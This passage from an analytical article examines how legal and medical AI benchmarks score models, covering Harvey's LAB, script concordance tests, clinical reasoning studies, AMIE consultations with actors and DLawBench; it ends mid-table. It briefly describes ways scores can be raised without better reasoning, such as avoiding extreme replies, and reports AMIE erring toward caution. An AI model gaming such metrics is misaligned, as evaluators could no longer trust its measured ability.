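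Version 1.1 of Artificial Analysis' test deals with part of this problem. Graders compare each report with the documents in the file and give it a zero if it contains a false statement that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Artificial Analysis developed the rule with Harvey, whose studies had found that such errors strongly affected which reports lawyers preferred. Muse Spark 1.3 satisfied 96.0% of the criteria, more than any other leading model, but it made an average of 1.68 serious false statements per task and scored 8.9%.

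The rule may also affect the rankings. In Vals AI's run, which doesn't use the rule, Meta's Muse Wonder Full was ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, with 23.3% against 16.3%. In Artificial Analysis' version, GPT-6.2 Astra was ahead, with 15.0% against 13.1%, and made about a tenth as many serious false statements. The two runs also used different graders and tools, so the rule may not fully explain the difference.

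Checking for false statements doesn't penalise warnings that are true but unimportant. Including some files with nothing wrong in them, or limiting the number of issues allowed in a report, might work better.

LAB tests ranking to some extent, because a wrong severity rating fails a criterion, but rating severity correctly isn't quite the same as making the important issues stand out in the report. The graders of *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, give separate marks for identifying the issues and for concentrating on the right ones. This is closer to what the Indian examiners wanted when they complained about long answers that obscured the main points. Competent lawyers also disagree about severity. If the rubric's rating is "high", a report that gives "medium" fails as a whole, even if a careful lawyer would have good reasons for that rating.

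### Valid issues that the authors missed

A rubric of planted issues gives no points for finding a real problem that whoever wrote it didn't notice. Such problems are more likely in LAB's long files, which contain many clauses that could interact in ways nobody planned.

Some evidence suggests that experts' own answers leave room for improvement. Thomson Reuters tests its product CoCounsel Legal on a set of legal tasks called CoCoBench. In one task, a client has received an antitrust complaint and wants a memo on the claims and possible defences. Automated checks cover every run, and experienced attorneys review the work for correctness, completeness, readability and overall judgment. Alexander (2026), in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, reports that attorneys preferred CoCounsel's work to the original expert-written answer on nearly 40% of 50 tasks. If that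 is right, a rubric based closely on the experts' answers would have given no credit for at least some of what made the product's answers better.

Thomson Reuters sells CoCounsel and ran this comparison itself, so someone else needs to repeat it. CoCounsel also failed to beat the expert on the other 60% or so. But however good CoCounsel is, a reviewer who can read the whole memo and change her mind about what matters can reward an unexpected insight, which a grader with 57 fixed criteria cannot. She may also reward good writing, though, or disagree with the next reviewer. *JudgmentBench* compares these two ways of grading directly.

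Harvey has a commercial interest too. LawNext, a legal technology news site, points out that Harvey's team decided what counts as good legal work, though it doesn't think this makes the benchmark unreliable. Anyone can inspect the public tasks and rubrics, and outside companies run the tests, which is more than most vendors offer.

Harvey trained its own model, Tenet, on about 1,750 tasks with the same structure as LAB's, rewarding it for the criteria it satisfied and the issues it solved. This nearly doubled the number of private LAB tasks it could complete. Tenet also improved on other companies' legal benchmarks, so it must have learned something more general than Harvey's preferences for memos. But as more companies train this way, a high LAB score will be weaker evidence that a model can find problems in a file built by someone else.

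### What the instruction gives away

In the version of the acquisition task that Artificial Analysis shows, the model has to check the contracts and an internal memo "for change of control and assignment provisions" and write a report for the deal team. The instruction specifies the kind of clause to look for, but the model still has to work out which documents contain one, what each clause means for the deal and how the clauses fit together. This is real legal work, and much harder than answering yes or no to whether a named issue is present, but it is mostly search and analysis rather than full issue-spotting.

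The owner of the engineering firm asked about a non-compete clause, and her lawyer noticed a missed renewal notice in a different contract. To test whether a model would notice this kind of problem, a benchmark would need an instruction about one subject and a planted issue about another. In a Crestview version, the instruction might be to report on change-of-control clauses, with an expired insurance policy hidden in the same file. The rubric would then have to allow for a model that sensibly mentions the policy in one line and continues with the report.

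Harvey has a harder set of tasks, LAB Diligence, that partly does this. The model has to identify the risks in an acquisition from a file of up to 80 million tokens (words or parts of words), far more than a model can read at once. The best existing model or coding agent that Harvey tested satisfied 43.8% of the criteria. Harvey then let a model delegate parts of the file to copies of itself and trained it to do so, which raised the figure to 60.1%. Most of the gain from training came from teaching the model to delegate more of the reading, because it had been delegating too little.

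## Written clinical cases that test reasoning under uncertainty

Harvey's rubrics don't allow for good lawyers disagreeing about how serious a risk is. Medical educators have a written test, the script concordance test, whose scoring does allow for such disagreement. Test-takers judge how a new fact changes a hypothesis, and their score depends on how many experts on a panel gave the same answer. The name comes from the theory that experienced doctors store what they know about an illness as a "script" linking it to typical findings and treatments.

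### How a script concordance test works

Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, give an example. A 63-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with weakness on her left side. The candidate reads this short description (the vignette), then a hypothesis, that she has a brain abscess, and then a new fact, that she had dental work a month ago. The candidate has to say what the new fact does to the hypothesis:

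- −2: excluded, or very nearly so
- −1: less likely
- 0: unchanged
- +1: more likely
- +2: certain or almost certain

The next question about the same woman starts afresh with a new hypothesis, that she has had a stroke, and a new fact, that she uses a vaginal oestrogen cream every day.

To make the scoring key, a panel of experienced doctors takes the test individually. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, give the usual rule:

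credit for a reply = panellists who gave that reply / panellists who gave the most popular reply

Suppose ten panellists answer the abscess question. Six choose +1, three choose 0 and one chooses +2. A candidate who replies +1 gets 6/6 = 1, one who replies 0 gets 3/6 = 0.5, and one who replies +2 gets 1/6 ≈ 0.17. Negative replies get 0. The final score is the candidate's average credit across all questions, as a percentage. This example uses ten panellists for simplicity, but Fournier and colleagues recommend at least 15 for important exams.

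Experts don't score 100% on such a test. An eleventh expert whose replies followed the same pattern as the panel's would average 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17 ≈ 0.77 on this question. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009), specialists averaged 76.7%, residents (doctors in specialist training) 71.2% and medical students 51.6%. A candidate who correctly predicted the panel's most popular reply every time would score 100% and beat nearly every expert without necessarily having better judgment.

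A multiple-choice question that divides the experts is a bad one. In this format, however, Fournier and colleagues report that questions with some disagreement are better at separating experienced candidates from inexperienced ones, although very wide disagreement is just noise. They also stress that 0 means the fact makes no difference, not "I don't know". Giving that answer takes experience. The lawyer who read the engineering firm's file needed the same skill, since most of what she read didn't matter.

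### Ten models and 750 questions

In 2025, Liam McCoy and his colleagues published a benchmark of 750 script concordance questions in *NEJM AI*. The questions came from ten medical datasets. Nine of these had not been released before, so AI models are less likely to have seen those questions in training. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors).

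According to the summary in PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the ten models, at 67.8%. GPT-4o scored 63.9%, o1-preview 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. Models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians. In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier version of the paper, the researchers were surprised that o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained o1-preview to reason before answering, which usually helps on medical tests.

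The models, especially those trained to reason, chose −2 and +2 too often. They also chose 0 too rarely. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that the models treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the models were overconfident.

Published scores on this benchmark seem to stop with models from the first half of 2025, so it is unclear whether the models of late 2026 still overreact to irrelevant facts.

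### How much the scoring rule matters

Critics attacked the scoring of script concordance tests long before anyone gave one to an AI model. In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) showed that answers at the ends of the scale (−2 and +2) tend to earn less credit than answers near the middle, so candidates could raise their scores a lot by never choosing them. In one exam they reanalysed, someone who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the real candidates.

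The rule can also reward contradictory replies. If five panellists choose −1 and the other five choose +1, both replies earn full credit, while the midpoint, 0, earns nothing.

Lubarsky and colleagues, who have helped develop the test, replied that the reanalysed exam had a panel of only eight. They repeated the analysis on three exams with panels of at least 15.

| Exam | Average of real candidates | Answering 0 throughout | Random replies |
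|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 59.3 | 52.2 | 35.8 |
| Neurology | 67.9 | 53.2 | 35.9 |
| General surgery | 68.1 | 51.7 | 42.6 |

With larger panels, answering 0 to every item no longer beat the average candidate. But in radiation oncology, this strategy still scored about as well as the average medical student, which Lubarsky and colleagues accepted was a serious threat to the test's validity. They found no sign that real candidates had used it.

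One remedy they tried was removing most of the questions that the panel most often answered with 0. This worked, but those questions test whether a candidate can recognise an irrelevant fact. Lineberry and colleagues recommend a scale with three replies instead of five, according to *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review of exams in German-speaking countries. This would remove the penalty for strong replies, although Lubarsky and colleagues found that random guessing scores higher on a three-point scale.

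The flaw probably lowers AI models' scores. A model that replies +2 to the abscess question agrees with most of the panel that the dental work makes an abscess more likely, but it gets only 0.17, while a model that considers the dental work irrelevant gets 0.5. Some of the gap between models and doctors may therefore come from how they use the scale. The labels are also inconsistent, because +1 describes a change ("more likely") and +2 describes how likely the hypothesis is after the new fact ("certain or almost certain"). If a diagnosis was already probable, a minor fact might reasonably lead to +2.

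Gemini's 52.1% is about what a test-taker would have earned by answering 0 to every question on the three exams in the table. Gemini answered different questions, so the comparison is rough, but its score alone is not enough to conclude that it reasons like a second-year student. A developer could probably also raise a model's score without improving its reasoning by telling it to avoid −2 and +2.

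The finding about extreme replies is more reliable than the scores because it comes from counting replies and doesn't depend on the credit rule. In the three exams that Lubarsky and colleagues studied, panellists chose −2 or +2 between 18% and 32% of the time. A model that calls diagnoses "almost certain" much more often than experts do could mislead a doctor, whatever its score. The finding about irrelevant facts doesn't depend on the credit rule either. Merging +1 with +2 and −1 with −2, then rescoring the models, would show how much of the gap remains when only the direction of a reply counts.

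### Checking updates against what happened to patients

Researchers don't need a panel's votes to study how models update their judgments. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) used the intensive-care records of 2,000 patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At several points in each patient's stay, they asked models to estimate the risk that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours.

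When the researchers added neutral information to the records, their main model, Qwen3-8B, did not change its estimates at all. This seems to conflict with what McCoy and colleagues found, though the irrelevant facts in that study may have been harder to recognise because doctors had written them to test other doctors.

Another problem was that Qwen3-8B relied heavily on earlier estimates. When the researchers kept the medical evidence the same but raised the earlier estimate from 10% to 90%, the new estimate rose by 26 percentage points. The model also reacted more to bad news than to good news. Strong evidence that a patient's breathing was getting worse raised the estimate by 45 points on average, while matching evidence of improvement lowered it by 26. Some of this difference could be justified, because the researchers had altered the records and nobody knows what would have happened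 to such patients.

These results provide little evidence about the strongest models. All eight models in the study were fairly small, and Qwen3-8B could barely do the underlying task. Given one record that preceded ventilation and one that did not, it would have assigned the higher risk to the first only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Twenty-nine cases in stages

A script concordance question supplies the hypothesis, but in practice doctors have to think of hypotheses themselves. They usually start with a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms. Making this list is the closest medical equivalent to spotting the legal issues in a client's file.

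*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The cases unfold in stages, with questions about the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. A model that failed at one stage still received the information for the next.

Every model in the study failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time but reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the work.

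The 80% figure depends on a strict rule. The questions told the model to select every option that applied, and an answer counted as a failure unless it included all the right options and no wrong ones. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of a perfect answer is

0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

so it fails 80% of the time. If a final diagnosis depends on a single choice, the same 85% means a failure rate of only 15%. Harvey's all-pass rates are low for the same reason.

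The 90% figure probably comes from a more lenient measure. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports failure rates below 40% for final diagnosis, and rates under 10% would not normally be described that way. When Rao and colleagues analysed accuracy instead of failures, differential diagnosis scored about 21 percentage points below final diagnosis. It was still the models' weakest area, but the gap was much smaller than in the headline figures.

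A failure rate also doesn't show what went wrong. Rao and colleagues concluded that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", which would make their lists too short. But a list with one condition too many fails too. In Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026), the study's corresponding author, Marc Succi, worried that a stroke patient might lose an hour while a model worked through conditions that should never have been on the list. Counting missing and extra conditions separately would show which problem is more common.

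No doctors answered the same questions, so we don't know how often doctors would have failed under this rule. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning settings where they could, which probably lowered some scores.

### A combined score that mostly squares the average

Rao and colleagues also introduced PrIME-LLM, a combined score meant to penalise models that are good at some stages and bad at others. They plot a model's accuracy on five kinds of question as the corners of a pentagon, then divide its area by the area that a perfect model would get. With the five accuracies written as r₁ to r₅, this works out as

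PrIME-LLM = (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁) / 5

A model that scores 0.9 on everything gets a PrIME-LLM score of 0.81. A model with four perfect scores and one score of 0.5 has the same average and gets 0.80, so the formula barely penalizes unevenness in this example. It mostly squares the average, which spreads the models out. Accuracies between 0.81 and 0.90 became PrIME-LLM scores between 0.64 and 0.78, but the two measures ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98.

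### Real emergency patients

*Science* published a much more favourable result on 30 April 2026. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's o1-preview and o1, both from late 2024, with hundreds of doctors in six experiments. McCoy was a co-author.

The most realistic experiment used the unedited records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. At three points in each patient's care, o1 and two attending physicians received the information available at that time and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other attending physicians graded the lists without being told who had written them, and in most cases they said they couldn't tell. The table shows how often a list included the true diagnosis or something very close to it.

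| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead over the two doctors was widest at triage, when the least information was available. This suggests that models can do well before a case is complete. But both doctors were specialists in internal medicine, and emergency doctors might have done better with patients who had just arrived.

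Results in the other experiments varied. On five cases about managing a patient's care, o1-preview had a median score of 89%, against 34% for doctors using conventional resources. allenlimd points out in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the rubric awards points for 22 items and deducts none for unnecessary or wrong tests, which favors long answers. Harvey's benchmark has the same weakness. In a Harvard Medical School news release, republished by Scientific Frontline as *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026), Brodeur acknowledged that a model could get the diagnosis right and still suggest needless tests that might harm the patient.

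Another experiment closely resembled a script concordance test. The researchers asked o1-preview to estimate the probability of a disease before and after a test result, in five cases that 553 doctors and other practitioners had already answered. The model did about as well as GPT-4 or slightly better, and the practitioners' estimates varied much more widely. In the case about reduced blood flow to the heart, its estimate after the test result was far more accurate than theirs. Yet o1-preview had done worse than experienced doctors on McCoy's questions. In this experiment, the correct answers were probabilities that experts had derived from published research, not a panel's votes, and the model could give any number instead of choosing from five labels. Five cases can't settle the matter, but they add to the suspicion that models lose some marks because of the scale itself.

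### Why the results differ

Rao and colleagues also tested o1, along with models up to a year newer, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, so the better results in *Science* aren't due to newer models. If the press release is right, all of the models Rao and colleagues tested failed on more than 80% of the differential diagnoses.

The scoring rules explain more. Suppose a patient with chest pain turns out to have a blood clot in the lung, and a model lists a blood clot, pneumonia, a heart attack, a torn aorta and inflammation around the heart. This list gets top marks under the rule in the emergency experiment because it includes the clot, and the other four entries don't affect the score. If the answer key for a teaching case also included a collapsed lung, the same list would fail under the rule that Rao and colleagues used, because it leaves that diagnosis out.

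Neither rule quite matches what a good doctor tries to do. A differential diagnosis guides the choice of tests, so leaving out a dangerous condition is a mistake even if the patient turns out not to have it. A better rule would penalise dangerous omissions heavily and the addition of harmless, unlikely conditions lightly. Brodeur and colleagues came nearest to this when they measured the proportion of "cannot miss" diagnoses that each list included. The median for o1-preview was 92%, but its lead over the doctors was not statistically significant.

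The tasks also differed. The teaching cases had answer keys written by medical authors, while the emergency records came from real patients whose diagnoses later became clearer. But o1 was only giving a second opinion, and Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency doctors often have to decide how urgently to treat a patient and where to send them, rather than name the disease. Even at triage, the records given to o1 contained only what a nurse or doctor had thought to ask about, examine and write down.

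## Simulated consultations with patient actors

In the diagnostic studies above, the models worked from information that someone else had already gathered. In a simulated consultation, a trained actor plays the patient and reveals much of the story only if the doctor asks. Medical schools have examined students this way since the 1970s, in objective structured clinical examinations (OSCEs). Google has adapted the format to compare doctors with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), its experimental AI system for medical consultations.

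### How an OSCE works

Candidates move through a series of short stations, and at many of them they consult an actor. The actor follows a scenario pack that sets out what the patient volunteers, what she reveals only when asked, and how she behaves.

*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the latest AMIE study, includes a sample pack for a patient actor. The actor plays Maria Lopez, 38, who has had a dull ache in her upper stomach for a week. She mentions the ache, nausea and burping straight away. If the doctor asks about medicines, she looks slightly concerned and adds that she has been taking ibuprofen nearly every day for her knee. The correct diagnosis is gastritis, an inflamed stomach, which the ibuprofen may have caused. Researchers now build simulated legal clients who hold back facts in the same way.

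Examiners usually score a consultation with a checklist of specific actions, a global rating of the whole performance, or both. The medical school at Leeds uses both in its final exam, as Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020) describe in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*. A typical station lasts 12 minutes and has 13 checklist items and a five-point global scale. The school fits a line relating students' checklist scores to their global ratings, then sets the pass mark at the checklist score the line predicts for a "borderline" student.

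*Development of a dynamic clinical assessment for finals* raises the concern that a candidate can collect many checklist marks, miss something essential and still pass. Maria's checklist has 20 points: six for taking the history, four for observation and examination, four for diagnosis, four for treatment and two for communication. Suppose a doctor never learns about the ibuprofen but does everything else perfectly. He loses one point for not asking about medicines and one for not stopping the drug. He might also lose one of the two points for recognising the gastritis and its likely cause, and half a point for his explanation. Maria would go on taking the drug that is probably hurting her, but the doctor would still score 16.5 out of 20, or about 83%, which was also AMIE's average in the study.

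Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) made a broader objection in the title of their paper, *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. Homer and colleagues cite a later review of 45 studies, in which Ilgen and colleagues concluded that the case for checklists was not as weak as people had thought.

### Why one case is not enough

A student who handles chest pain well may do badly with a confused patient. Medical educators call this case specificity, and it is the main reason why an OSCE has many stations. Trejo-Mejía, Sánchez-Mendiola and colleagues (2016) measured it among 278 students in Mexico City for *Reliability analysis of the objective structured clinical examination using generalizability theory*. Only 4.8% of the variation in station scores came from some students being better than others overall. About 51% came from students doing better at some stations than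 at others, mixed with random error. The usual formula shows what this means for an exam's reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1:

reliability = student variance / (student variance + student-by-station variance and error / number of stations)

With one station, this gives 4.8 / (4.8 + 51) ≈ 0.09, so the score is almost useless for ranking students. With the 18 stations the students took, it gives about 0.63. The paper reports 0.93, which is hard to reconcile with the variances it gives. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*, cite a review that found an average of 0.66 for medical school OSCEs, which is much closer to 0.63.

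Judging by Park and colleagues' data from a Korean exam, adding cases would improve reliability more than lengthening the checklists, although the researchers suggest the opposite could be true. On the first day of the exam, eight cases gave a reliability of 0.71. By the same kind of calculation, doubling the number of cases would raise this to about 0.83, while doubling the checklist items in each case would raise it to about 0.76.

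An AI system can complete far more stations than a student, so its average score can be fairly stable. The doctors in such studies each see fewer patients, about ten on average in the AMIE video study. The results can therefore show how AMIE compares with a group of doctors, but not whether a particular doctor is better or worse.

### From text chat to video

In the first AMIE study, published in *Nature* in 2025, AMIE and primary care physicians held text-chat consultations with patient actors. AMIE generally did as well as the physicians or better, including on diagnosis and empathy. An obvious objection is that doctors seldom consult with patients by text chat.

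A pilot for the video study compared text, voice and video consultations across 20 scenarios. Physicians averaged 55.6% of the checklist points by text, 66.7% by voice and 68.9% by video. AMIE's scores rose less, from 72.4% to 73.7% and 79.7%. In history-taking, AMIE led by 21 points by text, by less than one point by voice and by nine by video. The sample was small and a model graded the pilot, but having to type probably accounted for a good part of AMIE's early lead in history-taking.

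The main video study, from August 2026, used 100 new scenarios and 15 professional actors. It compared AMIE on video, a text-only AMIE, and ten US primary care physicians on video. After each consultation, AMIE or the physician filled in a form with possible diagnoses, a treatment plan and a decision on whether the patient needed to be seen in person. Another 20 physicians scored the consultations and the forms, and the same evaluator scored all three versions of a scenario.

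The video version of AMIE has three parts. One talks to the patient, another keeps a list of things to find out or explain, and the third monitors the video and audio for signs such as a cough. The table shows the average share of checklist points.

| Part of the checklist | AMIE, video | AMIE, text | Physicians, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 86% | 85% | 78% |
| Observation and examination | 74% | 41% | 47% |
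| Reasoning and diagnosis | 90% | 87% | 76% |
| Treatment plan | 79% | 78% | 67% |
| Communication | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| Overall | 83% | 75% | 68% |

AMIE on video beat the physicians by a statistically significant margin on every part. The largest difference was in examination, where AMIE more often asked patients to press on a sore spot or move a stiff joint. If every checklist divided its points as Maria's does, examination would account for about 5 points of AMIE's 15-point overall lead. Nagda and colleagues suggest that the physicians kept to their habit of leaving examinations for the clinic. They note that nobody knows yet how often such remote examinations are worth the patient's effort.

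The video seems to have added little to the accuracy of AMIE's diagnoses. AMIE ranked the correct diagnosis first in 91% of cases on video and 90% by text, compared with 77% for the physicians. The correct diagnosis was among the top three in 98% of cases for AMIE on video and 90% for the physicians, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most scenarios could apparently be solved by asking questions, so they are a good test of history-taking but a weak test of whether a doctor notices something the patient hasn't mentioned.

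AMIE had no clear advantage over the physicians in deciding what should happen next. Evaluators approved of its escalation decisions in 91% of cases and the physicians' in 83%. For follow-up recommendations, the figures were 94% and 92%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The ratings were yes-or-no, so they don't show whether the errors came from too much caution or too little. There were hints of both, as one actor found AMIE "more cautious, frequently recommending urgent care", while evaluators noted cases where it gave no advice about red flags, the warning signs of serious illness.

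### What the patient actors preferred

The actors rated AMIE higher than the physicians for assessing their condition (91% against 81%) and explaining it (88% against 79%). They rated the physicians higher for building rapport (82% against 81%), building a partnership (74% against 66%) and showing interest in them as a person (77% against 67%), but none of these three differences was statistically significant. The paper's abstract nevertheless states that the actors preferred physicians for rapport and partnership.

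Interviews with seven of the actors partly support the claim. They described human doctors as the "gold standard" for social connection and found AMIE's silences awkward, sometimes wondering whether the call had dropped. They also found AMIE's empathy more consistent than the doctors' and felt less rushed with it, although its consultations were slightly shorter (8.9 minutes on average, compared with 9.3 for the doctors).

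The evaluators rated AMIE clearly above the physicians for empathy, whereas the actors' ratings showed no reliable difference. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a real clinic, where physicians rated AMIE's empathy higher than patients did. Evaluators reading a transcript can check whether AMIE used sympathetic words, but they would have to ask the person it was talking to whether those words helped.

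### When a physician makes every decision

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE"), a version of AMIE that leaves every decision to an overseeing physician. g-AMIE interviews the patient by text chat. It may not give a diagnosis or recommend a test, treatment or referral for that patient, and a separate part of the system checks each reply for such advice. After the interview, g-AMIE writes notes with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The physician can edit the notes and the message before either approving the message or asking for a follow-up consultation.

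Two control groups worked under the same ban. One had 20 early-career physicians, and the other had ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants, who in many places work under a physician's supervision. Actors played each of the 60 scenarios once with g-AMIE and once with each group, and the overseeing physicians didn't know which of the three had done each interview.

| Measure | g-AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
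|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first (model grader) | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Good overall quality after oversight | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

The first row measures how well each group followed a rule under pressure, since the actors had instructions to ask about their diagnosis. When one asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE replied sympathetically that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities. Following this rule doesn't require judging when to escalate, because every patient goes to a physician. Read literally, the rule would even stop g-AMIE from telling someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance.

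The rule can also conflict with good care. In one scenario, a patient who had miscarried wrote that she didn't understand the term "complete mole" in her pathology report. A nurse practitioner explained the condition, said it can be associated with cancer and told her that her hormone levels should be monitored. Vedadi and colleagues treat this as a borderline case, but many supervisors would be glad that she got an answer. Experts also disagree about where advice begins. Three raters who labelled the turns of earlier AMIE conversations agreed 80% of the time, but in this study a single evaluator judged each interview.

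The proposed plans are better evidence about escalation. g-AMIE recommended escalation about as well as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants did, and better than the physicians. But overseeing physicians often had to add an escalation to plans from all three groups. In one example, g-AMIE's notes didn't mention that the patient might need to be admitted to hospital.

Each scenario also came with ten questions about red flags for the interview to cover. g-AMIE covered 64% of them on average, compared with 40% and 52% in the control groups. This is useful evidence about which questions a system asks, but a score based on coverage rewards asking every question, whether or not the case calls for it. Vedadi and colleagues point out that a strong clinician would not be expected to ask all or even most of the ten, because clinical reasoning depends heavily on the patient and the context.

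The human review did not reliably improve the results. The overseeing physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 6.7% of scenarios and made them worse in 21.7%. Independent evaluators thought the overseers had failed to edit the message appropriately in 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases. Some of this is expected, because a good diagnosis has more room to get worse, and the overseers had no special training and could not question the patient themselves. Still, reporting only the 93.3% approval rate would have made the oversight look much more effective than it was. Reviewing a case also took about 60% as long as a full text consultation in the first AMIE study, so it saved physicians only a modest amount of time.

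### What an actor can't reproduce

Simulated consultations test how a doctor decides what to ask and when to stop asking, which written cases mostly leave out. They can also test whether the doctor finds out what the patient wants. Maria's pack lists her private fear that she has cancer and her wish to eat normally again. None of the 20 points on her checklist is specifically for discovering the fear, although the general rating scales cover whether the doctor addressed her concerns.

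Each consultation in the video study was a first visit, and the scenarios left out routine care for chronic illness. A doctor who sees Maria again in three weeks finds out whether stopping the ibuprofen worked, and may have to admit that the diagnosis was wrong. Medical educators have tried to add some continuity by linking stations, as in *Modification of an OSCE format to enhance patient continuity*, and Google has tested a text version of AMIE over several simulated visits. But the scriptwriter usually has to decide in advance how the patient responds to treatment.

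Neither an unnecessary scan nor a missed tumour has real consequences in a simulation, so a doctor has less reason to weigh one risk against the other. Actors have also studied their symptoms beforehand, while real patients forget dates and contradict themselves. Google has begun to study AMIE with real patients, including in the clinic trial that Schaekermann (2026) announces in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

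Actors can't reproduce some signs of illness, so the video study left out skin conditions. It also excluded children, pregnant patients and hospital patients. To cover some of the gaps, Nagda and colleagues tested AMIE separately on short clips, many of them showing real patients. A model grader gave it 3% for nystagmus (involuntary eye movements), 24% for tremor and 29% for reading a patient's mood. A system could therefore score very well with actors and still miss signs that an experienced doctor would see at once.

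### Whether the comparison is fair

The physicians in the video study had to keep their cameras off, because AMIE has no face and the researchers wanted to limit the influence of appearance. This may well have made it harder for the physicians to build rapport. AMIE's synthetic voice was easy to recognise, so keeping the cameras off didn't hide which consultations were with AMIE. AMIE completed the form after the consultation by writing several drafts and combining them, which may have helped its scores for diagnosis and planning.

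The g-AMIE study put its control groups at a greater disadvantage, because they had to type and had no training in taking a history without giving advice. Physicians are used to advising patients during a consultation, and medical schools often teach them to tie each question to a possible diagnosis. One physician told a pregnant patient with epilepsy that he would order blood tests before the overseer had approved them, which broke the study's rule but is what a doctor would normally do. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the results as a measure of how clinicians perform in practice. Given the effect of typing in the later pilot, the gap in the table would probably be smaller if the clinicians had been trained for the task and could speak to their patients.

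Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded both studies, and its employees designed the systems and the tests. An outside organisation prepared the video scenarios, and independent physicians scored them. But the developers had spent months improving AMIE with automated tests that used the same kind of checklist. One of their main aims was more active physical examination, which is also where AMIE's lead was largest. The physicians compared with AMIE had practised on the 20 pilot scenarios, but mainly to get used to the procedure and the software. A fairer comparison would give them feedback on their pilot checklist scores before the main study and have an outside group run it. Google has so far released neither AMIE's code nor the recordings, so other researchers can't repeat the consultations or score them again.

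## Clients who leave out facts and goals

Legal clients also leave things out, often because they don't know what matters. Several benchmarks from 2026 have an AI model play the client, which is much cheaper than hiring an actor. The builders write down everything that matters in a case, remove part of it from the request, and give the model being tested a way to recover it, such as asking the client or reading a file. They then score the finished work and usually the model's questions too. The two scores can differ because a model may ask a good question and ignore the answer, or guess right without asking.

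In *PLAWBENCH*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler version with no client to answer questions. They turned real cases into clients' stories, leaving out key facts and adding misleading details, and the model has to work out what is missing. GPT-5.2 scored 79.6 on this task and 66.4 on analysing cases, according to the leaderboard in the benchmark's code repository, Skylenage's *PLawbench*. Models seem fairly good at finding gaps in a single story, but the task doesn't test what they would do with the answers.

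### A client with the wrong theory

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds a conversation with the client. It uses 461 court cases, 264 under Chinese law and 197 under US law, which 25 legal annotators divided into about 12 facts each. For every fact, the benchmark records what the client believes, in everyday language, and what the court found. The model that plays the client is given only the beliefs. The model being tested plays the lawyer and has up to ten turns with the client before it must write a memo. A panel of model graders then compares the conversation and the memo with the court's version.

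In one Chinese case, a factory worker called Huang signed a 4,000 yuan settlement on the day of leaving hospital after an accident at work. Huang believes pressure from the factory made the agreement invalid, but the appeal court cancelled it because it was grossly unfair. Huang had signed before anyone assessed the disability, and without knowing that the factory had applied the previous day for official recognition of the injury. A lawyer could discover these facts by asking for the documents and their dates. Olmo 3, one of the weakest models in the study, built its memo around Huang's theory and misstated the settlement as 40,000 yuan.

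The table shows the five measures, with scores for GPT-5.5, the best of the 26 models, and for GLM-5.1, which came ninth.

| Measure | What it counts | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact Coverage | Facts that the memo discusses, rightly or wrongly | 0.837 | 0.766 |
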